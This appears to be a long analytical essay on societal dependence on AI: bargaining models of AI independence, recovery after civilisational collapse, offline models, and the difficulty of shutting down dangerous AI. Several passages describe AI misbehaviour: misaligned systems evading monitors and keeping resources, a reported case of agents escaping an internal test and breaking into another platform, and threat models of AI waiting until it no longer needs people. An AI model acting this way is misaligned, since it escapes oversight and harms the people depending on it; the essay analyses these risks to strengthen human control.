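Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive for people. The share that restores their welfare is then 0.25, so the limit on *θ* is at most 0.75. If sustaining human labour took a share of 0.4, the limit would fall to 0.6. With the limit at 0.75, an AI with *θ* = 0.6 could gain by leaving people a share between 0.25 and 0.4. An AI with *θ* = 0.8 would leave them at most 0.2, and their welfare would be about 0.55, lower than before AI.

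The AI's productivity doesn't affect this limit, because higher productivity raises its output equally with and without people. In the model, more capable AI causes problems only if it also becomes more independent, which Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove.

Even below the limit, people may do badly if the AI is a much stronger bargainer. It then gives them only enough to keep them working or what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is more. If a share of 0.1 keeps them working and a breakdown would leave them with half of their old welfare, they would end up with about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before AI. A supplier of something the AI needs is also in a weak position if the AI can get it elsewhere.

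Once *θ* reaches 1, people can be better off than before only if the AI is aligned with them, meaning that it gives weight to their welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the model. With people's share still at 0.25, an AI that can use all the resources to produce 10 units of what it wants must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.80. If it can produce 100 units, the minimum is 0.98. These figures depend on how one measures the welfare of people and the AI, but the required weight approaches 1 if the AI always has a valuable use for more resources.

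### Objections and replies

One objection from biology is that very unequal partners often stay together. Mohseni replies that this happens because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their essential functions. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domestic animals that people still want are numerous, but people decide how they live.

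Economists might object that people will keep useful work even if AI is better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited and more gets done if it is used where its lead is greatest and people do the rest. Mohseni agrees that this can make human work valuable, but points out that the work must be worth more than the share people need. In the example, human work worth 0.2 to the AI isn't enough if people need 0.25.

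Growth could reduce the share of resources people need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive for people, a share of 0.01 would restore their old welfare, and the limit could be as high as 0.99. Mohseni accepts that this makes people easy to satisfy, but an AI with *θ* = 1 and no concern for them would still have no reason to give them even 1%. People also need some land, food and energy, however good the technology becomes.

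Mohseni says that an AI that doesn't need people but has unlimited uses for resources would compete with them for land and energy, though Mohseni grants that people would lose nothing if it left them alone. This is one of the points the model depends on most, because it assumes that an AI without a deal would have all the resources. Today's AI systems own almost nothing. If an AI with *θ* = 0.8 could get only half of the resources after a breakdown, it would accept any human share below 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Mohseni would count this as people's power to make the AI worse off, not as mutual benefit, but it would still protect their welfare. That protection would weaken if AI gained control of more factories, land and power stations.

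Laws might provide the same protection. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* includes a simulation in which a society with moderate governance of AI recovered from shocks to a state that was good for both humans and AI. Without governance it also recovered quickly, but to a state with much more conflict. The simulation's equations assume that governance reduces conflict, which is the point in dispute. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. If people can't, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI, and either would have to be aligned with people.

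Alignment may not last either. Suppose that aligned AI systems leave people a quarter of the resources, that misaligned ones keep everything, and that systems spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take away 40% of their resources, the expected penalty is 20%. That is less than the 25% they gain by not sharing, so misaligned systems spread faster than aligned ones. Developers might prevent this by choosing which systems to copy, and Mohseni counts that choice as a kind of penalty.

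In the model, mutual need stops protecting people once AI no longer needs them. The model can't predict how soon that might happen, because nobody has measured *θ*. As of 2026, *θ* is probably close to zero for AI as a whole, since people still provide its power, chips and repairs.

### A dilemma about AI that can manage alone

The biology and the bargaining model together suggest a dilemma, though this is an inference, and Mohseni doesn't discuss catastrophes of this kind. AI that depends on people to operate is a poor backup in a severe pandemic because it fails when they do. Making it independent of them could keep the water running while they are ill, but would leave them with less leverage over it.

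In the earlier example, where the limit is 0.75, an AI with *θ* = 0.5 could still have a good reason to trade with people, but it would lose half of its output if they all stopped working. An AI with *θ* = 0.9 would lose only a tenth, but trade alone could no longer keep people as well off as they were before AI.

The dilemma would matter much less if people could be confident that the AI was aligned with them, because they would not need leverage over it. How much it matters also depends on how long the AI can operate without people. With enough fuel, spare parts and capable robots, an AI system might run a water plant for six months without being able to make new chips. Such a system would be useful in most pandemics but would still need people in the long run. A catastrophe that kept people from working for many years would pose a harder problem, because only an AI that could replace its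 own chips and power stations would keep running throughout.

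## Rebuilding after a collapse, with and without AI

Some catastrophes would stop most vital functions at once, and the survivors would have to rebuild them. The factor *e* in the product *c* × *g* × *e* is the chance that a vital function fails and stays failed. AI could lower *e* by teaching people how to rebuild, or raise it if they had never learned to manage without AI.

In a study of whether a collapse would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, for more than six months. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not recreate today's institutions and technologies. A society with clean water, reliable harvests and some electricity would have recovered its vital functions even without airlines.

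### What survivors would need

Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth without too much inbreeding would take at least 100 to 1,000 people. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 8 million people in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that the risk is higher if they aren't. A nuclear winter, for instance, would ruin many groups' harvests at once.

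Survivors would also have a "grace period" of perhaps one to ten years, when they could live partly on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them would know what to do. The outlook is much worse if crops won't grow at all. People could then live on food made by microbes, but *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that small groups would struggle to make or maintain the equipment.

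The best-known guide to the next steps is *The Knowledge* (2014) by the scientist Lewis Dartnell, which Rodriguez summarises in a separate draft on technological recovery. With crop rotation, manure and simple tools, one farmer can feed five other people, freeing them for other work. Some of the most valuable medicine is also simple. People can boil water, dig latrines, make soap from plant oil and wood ash, and treat dehydration from diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt.

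Many of the techniques Dartnell describes help people develop the next. People can fire bricks over wood to build a crude kiln, then use it to make better bricks for a better kiln. Eventually, the improved kilns can make glass and help with metalworking. Scrap lets people skip many steps. During the Bosnian War, for example, people built floating generators from old car alternators.

Survivors would also have to trust each other enough to cooperate, and a technical manual can't supply that trust. A blacksmith can't spend all day at the forge unless farmers will trade food for tools, and farmers won't plant a field if they expect an armed gang to take the crop.

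### How likely recovery is

Rodriguez's draft, written in 2019 and 2020, starts from a pessimistic case in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several regions once the climate became stable, so Rodriguez expects it to return within years. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Rodriguez guesses that, if history were rerun, industry would arise about 10,000 years after farming, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did.

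Survivors would have a head start, which Rodriguez estimates as a series of multipliers on the speed of recovery:

| What survivors inherit | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Materials, minus the resources already used up | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to better hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
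| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together, these factors multiply the speed of recovery by about 3 to 90, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the unlucky version. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, the factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the multiplier would be roughly 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than the original process.

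Rodriguez then puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99%. This is the chance that no natural disaster wipes out humanity first, if the risk of that is 1 in 870,000 a year. At 1 in 14,000 a year, which Rodriguez also considers, the bottom of the range falls to 32%. Both estimates assume that people will recover given enough time, so they leave out anything else that might stop them permanently.

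One such obstacle is fuel, because earlier generations used up much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that one surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. That shows there is still coal near the surface, but the mine uses enormous machines that survivors would not have. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood and melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore. Rodriguez is less confident that the resources would last through several collapses.

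Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Rodriguez had come to think that permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

Weapons are another obstacle. The researcher Luke Kemp, interviewed in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, argues that collapses bring surges in violence as elites try to regain control, and that these elites would now have nuclear weapons. The danger from old stockpiles should fade, since many warheads need tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. But a society that rebuilt its industry could make new weapons long before it had stable institutions to control them.

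### What past collapses can show

Past societies often recovered from collapse. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, reviews a study that used radiocarbon dates to track populations over the last 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Populations that declined more often tended to recover faster. Jehn suspects that modern civilisation would recover more slowly because it has had little experience of decline.

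Jehn also estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, based on how long each stage typically took in the past. This is slower than Rodriguez's main estimate, partly because Jehn gives survivors no general head start from books and scrap. Technology already developed in other countries helped China reduce the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years. After a global collapse, there might be no such countries to provide it.

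The historical record also covers little of ordinary people's lives. *The people's history of collapse* notes that historians have relied mostly on records and remains left by rulers and the literate, who had the most to lose. Kemp points out that people grew taller and healthier after Rome fell, and that most people could go back to farming or foraging when a state failed. Kemp thinks a global collapse would be far worse because most people today have specialised jobs and depend on worldwide infrastructure. Relying on AI to run that infrastructure would add to that dependence.

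### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated 1,000 years of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures. They wanted to know how much of the time a civilisation would be active, partly because this affects whether astronomers on other planets could detect it.

In each simulated year, technology grows by a fixed amount and the stock of resources shrinks by a fixed amount. Civilisation collapses if the resources run out or if a random hazard strikes. Three numbers then describe what happens:

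- Collapse depth is the share of technology that survives.
- Recovery delay is the number of years in which nothing grows.
- Recovery fraction is the share of the original resources available when activity resumes.

Blanco and colleagues simulated each future 200 times, with small random changes to most of the inputs. In the table, results marked "about" are estimates calculated from the inputs and the reported numbers of collapses, and the other results come directly from the paper.

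| Future | Yearly hazard | Delay (years) | Recovery fraction | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age (equal and abundant) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Out of Eden (harmony with nature and machines) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Transhumanism (technologically integrated, post-biological) | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.80 | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina (rapid technological expansion) | 0 | 70 | 0.35 | 91% |
| Ouroboros (repeated collapse and regrowth) | 0 | 70 | 0.35 | 87% |
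| Sword of Damocles (high technology, high risk) | 0.005 | 50 | 0.25 | about 78% |
| Big Brother is Watching (authoritarian, scarce resources) | 0.003 | 40 | 0.15 | about 60% |
| Wild West (deregulated and competitive) | 0.001 | 70 | 0.10 | about 60% |
| Restoration (rebuilding after an earlier collapse) | 0.001 | 60 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Living with the Land (low-impact) | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 38% |

Sword of Damocles most closely resembles a society that depends on powerful but fragile technology. At a yearly hazard of 0.005, civilisation collapses once every 200 active years on average. If each collapse causes a 50-year delay, civilisation is active for 200 of every 250 years, or 80% of the time. Cutting the delay to 25 years raises this to 200 of every 225 years, or 89%.

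The full simulation gives a similar result. It had about 4.5 collapses per run. At 50 years each, these leave civilisation inactive for 225 years out of 1,000 and active about 78% of the time. This is slightly below 80% because only a quarter of the resources come back after a collapse. That quarter lasts 400 years, so some active periods end when resources run out before any hazard strikes.

The rough calculation also shows how prevention compares with faster recovery. If *h* is the yearly hazard and *t* the delay in years, the share of time active is

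1 / (1 + *ht*)

Halving either the hazard or the delay therefore raises activity to 89%. But halving the hazard results in about 2.2 collapses per 1,000 years, compared with 4.4 if the delay is halved instead, and each collapse could kill billions of people. If AI halved the hazard but people's dependence on it doubled the delay, civilisation would be active 80% of the time, as before. There would be half as many collapses, but the survivors of each one would have to wait a century instead of 50 years for civilisation to recover.

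The ranking of the ten futures is much less informative. Blanco and colleagues derived the values for collapse and recovery from the story behind each future and say that these values are "not based on empirical observation". Transhumanism's good results therefore partly reflect the values they chose for it. Its resources would last 25,000 years, so only the random hazard can cause a collapse within the 1,000 years simulated. With a hazard of 0.0005 per year, about 61% of runs should escape any collapse, and about two-thirds did. With the hazard from Sword of Damocles, fewer than 1% would. Living with the Land ranks last because it uses up resources 25 times as fast as Transhumanism, even though its story describes a low-impact society.

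Blanco and colleagues found that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually had the largest effects, though the hazard mattered most in Sword of Damocles. Collapse depth had almost no effect, because in the equations the level of technology doesn't influence resources, hazards or the delay, and a civilisation counts as active whenever it has any resources left. A society that kept 20% of its technology would therefore count as active in the same way as one that kept 90%.

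This is a serious limitation for judging AI, because if AI survived a collapse, its most likely benefit would be preserving technology and know-how. Blanco and colleagues argue that stored knowledge would raise the recovery fraction, and that making it understandable to later generations would shorten the delay. Both ideas are reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test them.

### If AI survives at scale

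A severe pandemic might leave many data centres intact. If survivors could keep some running, AI could help them design a water system, diagnose diseases or train new electricians. After the first few months, this help would depend mainly on how long the hardware could last without factories to make replacements.

*ReviveMoE* cites failure rates of 2 to 5% a month. Without repairs, only 5 to 30% of machines would still work after five years at those rates, and at most 9% after ten. Lee suggests that restarting the chip industry could take decades if its workforce had died. If these figures are right, almost all of today's AI capacity would be gone before new chips arrived, unless AI could help people restart the factories much sooner.

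But survivors wouldn't need AI at today's scale. Suppose a region has 10,000 working AI servers, runs only 100 of them and keeps the rest switched off as spares. If 2% of the running servers failed each month, the region would need 24 replacements a year, and the spares would last about 400 years. At 5% a month, they would last 165 years. Real spares would become unusable sooner, because batteries, capacitors and stored data deteriorate even in a dry room. Still, the arithmetic suggests that careful rationing could turn a few years of AI into several decades, provided survivors started before they wore out or stripped most of the machines.

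Survivors could probably generate enough power to run an AI model. A server with eight AI chips can run a large downloadable model and uses roughly 10 kilowatts. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That would run the server for nearly 14 hours a day on average, though the wind would not always blow when people needed answers. The same windmill could pump water or power a clinic's lights and refrigerator, so people would have to decide whether the AI's advice was worth the electricity.

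Survivors would also need the model's files on a machine they control. Many companies offer their best models only over the internet, so a town could have thousands of chips and no legal or practical way to run those models. A region that stores a large open model, with the software and instructions for starting it offline, would be much better prepared than one that only has a data centre nearby.

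### If only small offline models survive

Many people could still have a small AI model after a collapse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) keeps several on a USB stick for this purpose, and describes them as a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, by a former paramedic who teaches emergency management, recommends packing one for hurricanes. Survivors would also need a working computer to run the model.

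Small models can store a lot of factual knowledge. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested a 9-gigabyte model on all 529,939 available clues from 41 seasons of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The model answered 67% correctly overall and 88% of the science clues. It also answered 65% of the clues that aired after its training ended, so it hadn't simply memorised the show. A leading model that people can't download answered about 95% of a small sample of clues correctly.

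Quiz questions mostly test facts, while rebuilding requires long sets of instructions in which one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a whole ten-step procedure right only about 60% of the time. Some mistakes would be easy to notice and do little harm. If a kiln cracks because the recipe was wrong, its builders can try again, but a wrong dose of medicine might kill the patient before anyone noticed the mistake.

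First aid is a good test of this. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, trained a very small model on first-aid questions and ran it offline on a phone, where it took about 15 seconds to finish an answer. Four larger AI models graded its answers to 41 emergency questions from 0 to 5, and a medical professional who checked some of the answers gave similar marks. The best version averaged 2.51. None of its answers earned a 5, and 13% of the grades were 0 or 1, which meant the answer was dangerous, misleading or wrong.

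The model dates from 2024 and is much smaller than the ones a good laptop can run, so this result probably understates what survivors could have. The marking was also strict and required some details that the training data left out. But having the model check its own answers for danger barely changed its average score.

Survivors would also find it hard to check a model's claims, because they might have nothing to compare them with. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and other websites. These sources supported 79% of the claims by Llama 3.3, a downloadable model, about subjects that all three models covered, but only 65% of its claims about more obscure subjects. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, and the sources contradicted only about 1% of the claims in a random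 sample from another of the models.

### Books, encyclopedias and models

People can keep both a model and an encyclopedia. Willison cites a comparison in which the text of the English Wikipedia took up 13.8 gigabytes, less than some AI models that run on laptops. A version with pictures takes about 130 gigabytes and can run on a tiny computer that uses a couple of watts and has far too little memory for a useful AI model. Wikipedia has mistakes too, but its text stays the same each time someone reads it, and it lists sources.

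A model is most useful to people who don't know what to look up. A parent whose child has severe diarrhoea may never have heard of oral rehydration but can describe the symptoms. The model can suggest the term and find the relevant page, and the parent can take the recipe from the page itself.

Research on pairing AI models with searchable texts is encouraging but limited. *Pocket RAG* (2026) found that small offline models answered first-aid questions more accurately when they could search texts based on World Health Organization guidance. The questions were multiple-choice, and answering those is easier than advising a frightened person. Salvi and colleagues found only a small gain from search, which may have been due to chance, but their model searched the same first-aid examples it had trained on. Giving a model a reliable manual with information it hadn't trained on should help more.

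Small models don't need much power. If a laptop uses 50 watts while running a model, an hour of use a day takes 50 watt-hours, which a 100-watt solar panel can supply in about half an hour of full sun. A phone needs far less. However, *Pocket RAG* didn't measure energy use. A panel also needs a suitable charger and cables, which can break too.

Ageing hardware is a bigger problem. A laptop's battery may wear out within five to ten years, although many laptops can then run directly from a solar panel and a car battery. Flash memory slowly loses its data when left unpowered, so people would have to keep copying the files to new drives. With several spare laptops and some care, a village might keep a model running for 10 to 20 years. That is long enough to help the first generation through the hardest period, but far short of the centuries that full recovery might take.

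Books can last for centuries in a dry place. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) compares ways of keeping knowledge and rates computer code as reliable as print. That is true while people maintain the archives, but after a collapse a printed page needs only light and a reader who knows the language. If survivors can run an AI model only for a short time, its best use may therefore be to help them choose, translate and copy out what they will need after their computers fail.

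### Knowing how to do things

Even a perfect library would leave out much of what skilled people know. Philosophers distinguish *knowing that* something is true from *knowing how* to do it; for example, someone who has read everything about bicycles may still be unable to ride one.

Well-equipped people have died because they lacked local know-how. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition of the 1840s, in which more than 100 British explorers died after their ships became trapped in the Arctic ice. Inuit people lived in the same region, but the explorers didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. People also can't always learn a skill from the objects it produced. Europeans lived among Roman buildings for centuries, but mostly couldn't make comparable concrete until the 1800s.

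People can learn more know-how from books than these cases suggest. In the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and other people have since done the same by following published instructions. Those people had food, spare time and shops that sold anything they couldn't make, so their work was much easier than it would be for survivors. They still learned by trying, failing and rereading the instructions.

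AI could help survivors learn practical skills faster by answering questions when something goes wrong. A model that can interpret photographs might recognise a bad weld or an infected wound. But it can't put a learner's hands in the right position, and a text-only model has only the details the learner thinks to mention. A living expert would usually be better, so AI would help most where nobody with the skill had survived.

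### If no AI survives

A society that had relied heavily on AI and lost it in the collapse would have to recover with books, scrap and whatever its people still remembered. It might be worse off than a society that had never used AI, because fewer people would have practised the necessary work, more of the instructions might exist only in digital form, and modern tractors, pumps and power stations might not start without software that no longer runs.

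If AI had made society richer before the collapse, survivors might have more solar panels, stored food and spare parts, which could offset some of this. Basic farming and hygiene would be fairly easy to recover in either society, because many people still practise them and the instructions are short. The two societies would differ most in restarting complex systems such as power grids, where a delay of even a few months could ruin equipment and use up the supplies needed for a quick recovery.

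A country can find out in advance which vital skills too few of its people have. People concerned about global catastrophes have proposed recovery drills, in which a team tries to rebuild an important technology with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. Another proposal is to bury shipping containers of simple machines and instructions around the world, after testing whether ordinary people can use them.

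Such drills could also measure how much AI helps. Organisers could ask 60 teams of people with no relevant training to make a contaminated water supply safe and build a generator from scrap. Twenty teams would get printed manuals, 20 would get an offline AI model on a laptop, and 20 would get both. Inspectors would record how many teams succeeded, how long they took and how many dangerous mistakes they made. Halfway through, the organisers could take away the laptops to see which teams could carry on.

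## When AI is the danger and society cannot switch it off

In the catastrophes discussed so far, people lose AI and have to cope without it. If AI is itself the danger, because it is pursuing goals nobody intended or because criminals control it, people may have to shut it down themselves. A country that shuts down the AI running its power grid and food deliveries would cause itself some of the same disruption as a solar storm. How soon it can act depends on how well it can manage without that AI.

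Stopping a dangerous system takes the technical ability to stop it, the legal authority to do so, and the ability to live without it. Somebody also has to recognise the danger and act. Escalators meet the first three requirements, since they have a red stop button that anyone may press, and people can still walk on them once they stop. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell and became trapped in an escalator near Boston that February. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

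### Able to stop, but not ready

Switching off a single model on known machines is often practical and effective. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this may stop one component but not the process it belongs to. If an AI system has already sent thousands of wrong orders to suppliers, switching it off doesn't recall those orders. The model, the servers and the equipment it controls may also belong to different companies, so that no single company can stop everything.

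Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops harmful AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that the study kept. Where a stop would have been feasible, people mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, and the legal or institutional authority in cases of economic, social or informational harm. The 80% may exaggerate the problem, since a danger that somebody stops early is less likely to be reported. Most of these incidents were far smaller than a global catastrophe.

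AI models are easier to withdraw when few organisations depend on them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored full access by 1 July. One model had been public for only three days and the other was available only to a small group, so few organisations could have come to depend on them.

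The Pentagon took much longer to give up Anthropic's Claude. In March the defence secretary gave it six months to stop using the model, because of a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use rather than any danger from the model. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who deliberately delayed the change and others who went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war on Iran, according to Fortune (2026).

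*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. An appeals court upheld the ban later that month (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems.

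The staff might have moved faster if Claude had been dangerous. Some were stalling because they expected the dispute to end. But the Pentagon could also switch to models from OpenAI and Google, which wouldn't help in an emergency where all the leading models had the same dangerous flaw.

### What the law leaves out

Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when a system may start again. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but doesn't define a safe state. The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system; the June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure.

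The law also barely addresses how people would manage after AI is shut down. American continuity rules for health records, the power grid and banks cover emergency operations and recovery, but Perez finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The AI laws don't require this either. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a minimum service.

A hospital that can work on paper when its computers fail has already prepared for losing AI, even if no rule mentions it, provided the staff can really do the work on paper. But a recovery plan may instead focus on getting the usual system running again quickly, which helps after an outage but not when the government has ordered the system to stay off.

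Two American proposals addressed the disruption a shutdown could cause. A California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, lists moving dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" among the measures the government should consider requiring. An earlier version of the same AI would be a poor fallback if it had the same fault.

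### Comparing a shutdown with waiting

Suppose that a government receives a warning about the AI that runs its power grid and hospital supplies, and that investigators need a month to find out whether the warning is right. If officials leave the system on, there is a probability *p* that it causes a disaster during that month and kills a million people. If they turn it off, they prevent the disaster, but the loss of service kills *S* people. Counting only deaths, they should turn it off if

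*p* × 1,000,000 > *S*

Suppose that stopping without a fallback would kill 50,000 people through blackouts and missing medicines. Stopping is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 5%. If the country has manual procedures that it has tested, and using them for a month would kill 2,000 people, stopping is worthwhile once *p* is above 0.2%.

Now suppose that *p* is 1%. Both governments have the same off switch, legal powers and evidence, but the one without a fallback should leave the system on and accept 10,000 expected deaths, while the one with a fallback should turn it off and accept 2,000.

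Testing matters because officials have to decide before they know whether the fallback works. If they give untested procedures a 50% chance of working as planned, and expect 50,000 deaths otherwise, the expected harm of a shutdown is 26,000 deaths:

| Fallback | Expected deaths from a month's shutdown | Danger at which stopping is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 5% |
| Untested, with a 50% chance of working | 26,000 | 2.6% |
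| Tested | 2,000 | 0.2% |

These numbers are invented, and they assume the shutdown works. If it removed only half the danger, every figure in the last column would double. The procedures also have to last as long as the investigation, so a generator with a week's fuel wouldn't be enough.

The decision is hard even with a good fallback. If officials stop the system whenever the danger reaches 0.2%, about 499 of every 500 shutdowns at that level will prevent nothing. Each one will still kill 2,000 people, and the public will know who ordered it. Officials may therefore wait longer than the calculation justifies, especially if they have been wrong before.

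Waiting can also leave society with much worse choices. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND, found global emergency options highly uncertain and very damaging, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

### Keeping the right to withdraw but losing the ability

Even without an emergency, a country can lose the ability to stop using AI. In the example, if the people who know the manual procedures retire and nobody replaces them, *S* rises from 2,000 towards 50,000. The danger needed to justify a shutdown then rises from 0.2% towards 5%, even though no law has changed and the off switch still works. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the practical ability to reverse the delegation is what matters, rather than the nominal right to do so.

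Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to the whole of society. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because governments and companies need them. A state needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out its policies and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI provides the income, administration and security, the state has less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them.

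Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. A parliament could vote to stop using the AI, but few members would dare to if no officials remembered how to assess taxes or pay pensions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on people to notice and resist, because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they have an income, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

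In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People organise, go on strike and change their minds about technologies, and fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. In one sign of resistance, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

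This objection makes it less likely that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. Jedlička also includes lock-in among the forces that could shape the outcome. The disagreement depends largely on timing. A strike by power-station workers is a serious threat only while the station needs them. Resistance is therefore more likely to work before people have lost their jobs and skills, when the danger may still look small.

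### AI's need for people

AI cannot yet carry on without people, and this dependence may protect them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes a study of how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. The researchers concluded that AI could succeed only if it had the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to carry on without people.

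Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had escaped human control could wait until it no longer needed people. On this view, AI's reliance on human labour delays the danger without removing it, though the delay could give people time to regain control.

The protection is also weaker against harm short of extinction. Even AI that needed every power-station worker could do great harm while leaving those workers alive. A system that is malfunctioning, or that criminals are using, may also do enormous damage even if doing so threatens its own survival.

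Mutual dependence also limits how far people can use their leverage in the bargaining model. The threat to withhold electricity from AI is only as credible as people's ability to live without AI. If cutting off the data centres would also close the hospitals, carrying out the threat would kill as many people as any other shutdown. A tested fallback would therefore make the threat more credible and a shutdown less deadly.

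### Using AI against dangerous AI

Switching off all AI could remove the best defense against a dangerous one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it before anyone there knew where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later. AI helped the defenders in this case, but the case doesn't show how much the human staff could have done alone.

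*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. They gave high priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed advance plan. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate. Such exercises can't show which measures would work, but the Hugging Face case suggests that the participants' uncertainty about the attacker is realistic.

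Defenders would therefore want to turn off only the AI they suspect. That is easier if they have another AI, built by a different developer, that they still trust. They could use it to look for the attacker while people run the power and water supplies by hand.

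## Ways to keep the benefits and limit the dependence

People can run a water supply by hand in an emergency only if somebody has kept the hand controls and trained people to use them. Pendleton and colleagues urge American governments and companies to build in such protections now, using practices that have already reduced the risks of other new technologies. They expect reversing course to become very expensive once AI is embedded in critical infrastructure, and they think the current boom in AI investment is strong enough to absorb the cost of resilience measures. Their argument for acting early is plausible. A company designing a new water plant can include hand-operated valves fairly cheaply, but adding them ten years later may mean closing the plant, and by then the operators who knew how to use them may have retired.

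### Testing whether people can take over

Manual operation is most useful when a cyberattack or outage has disabled the AI but left the equipment working, as when Ukraine ran its power grid by hand. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, advises hospitals to map the work that depends on outside systems, decide how they will reconnect, and test their fallback procedures with the people who deliver care. Nurses need to take part in these tests because a manager who confirms that the paper forms exist still can't tell whether nurses can run a ward with them.

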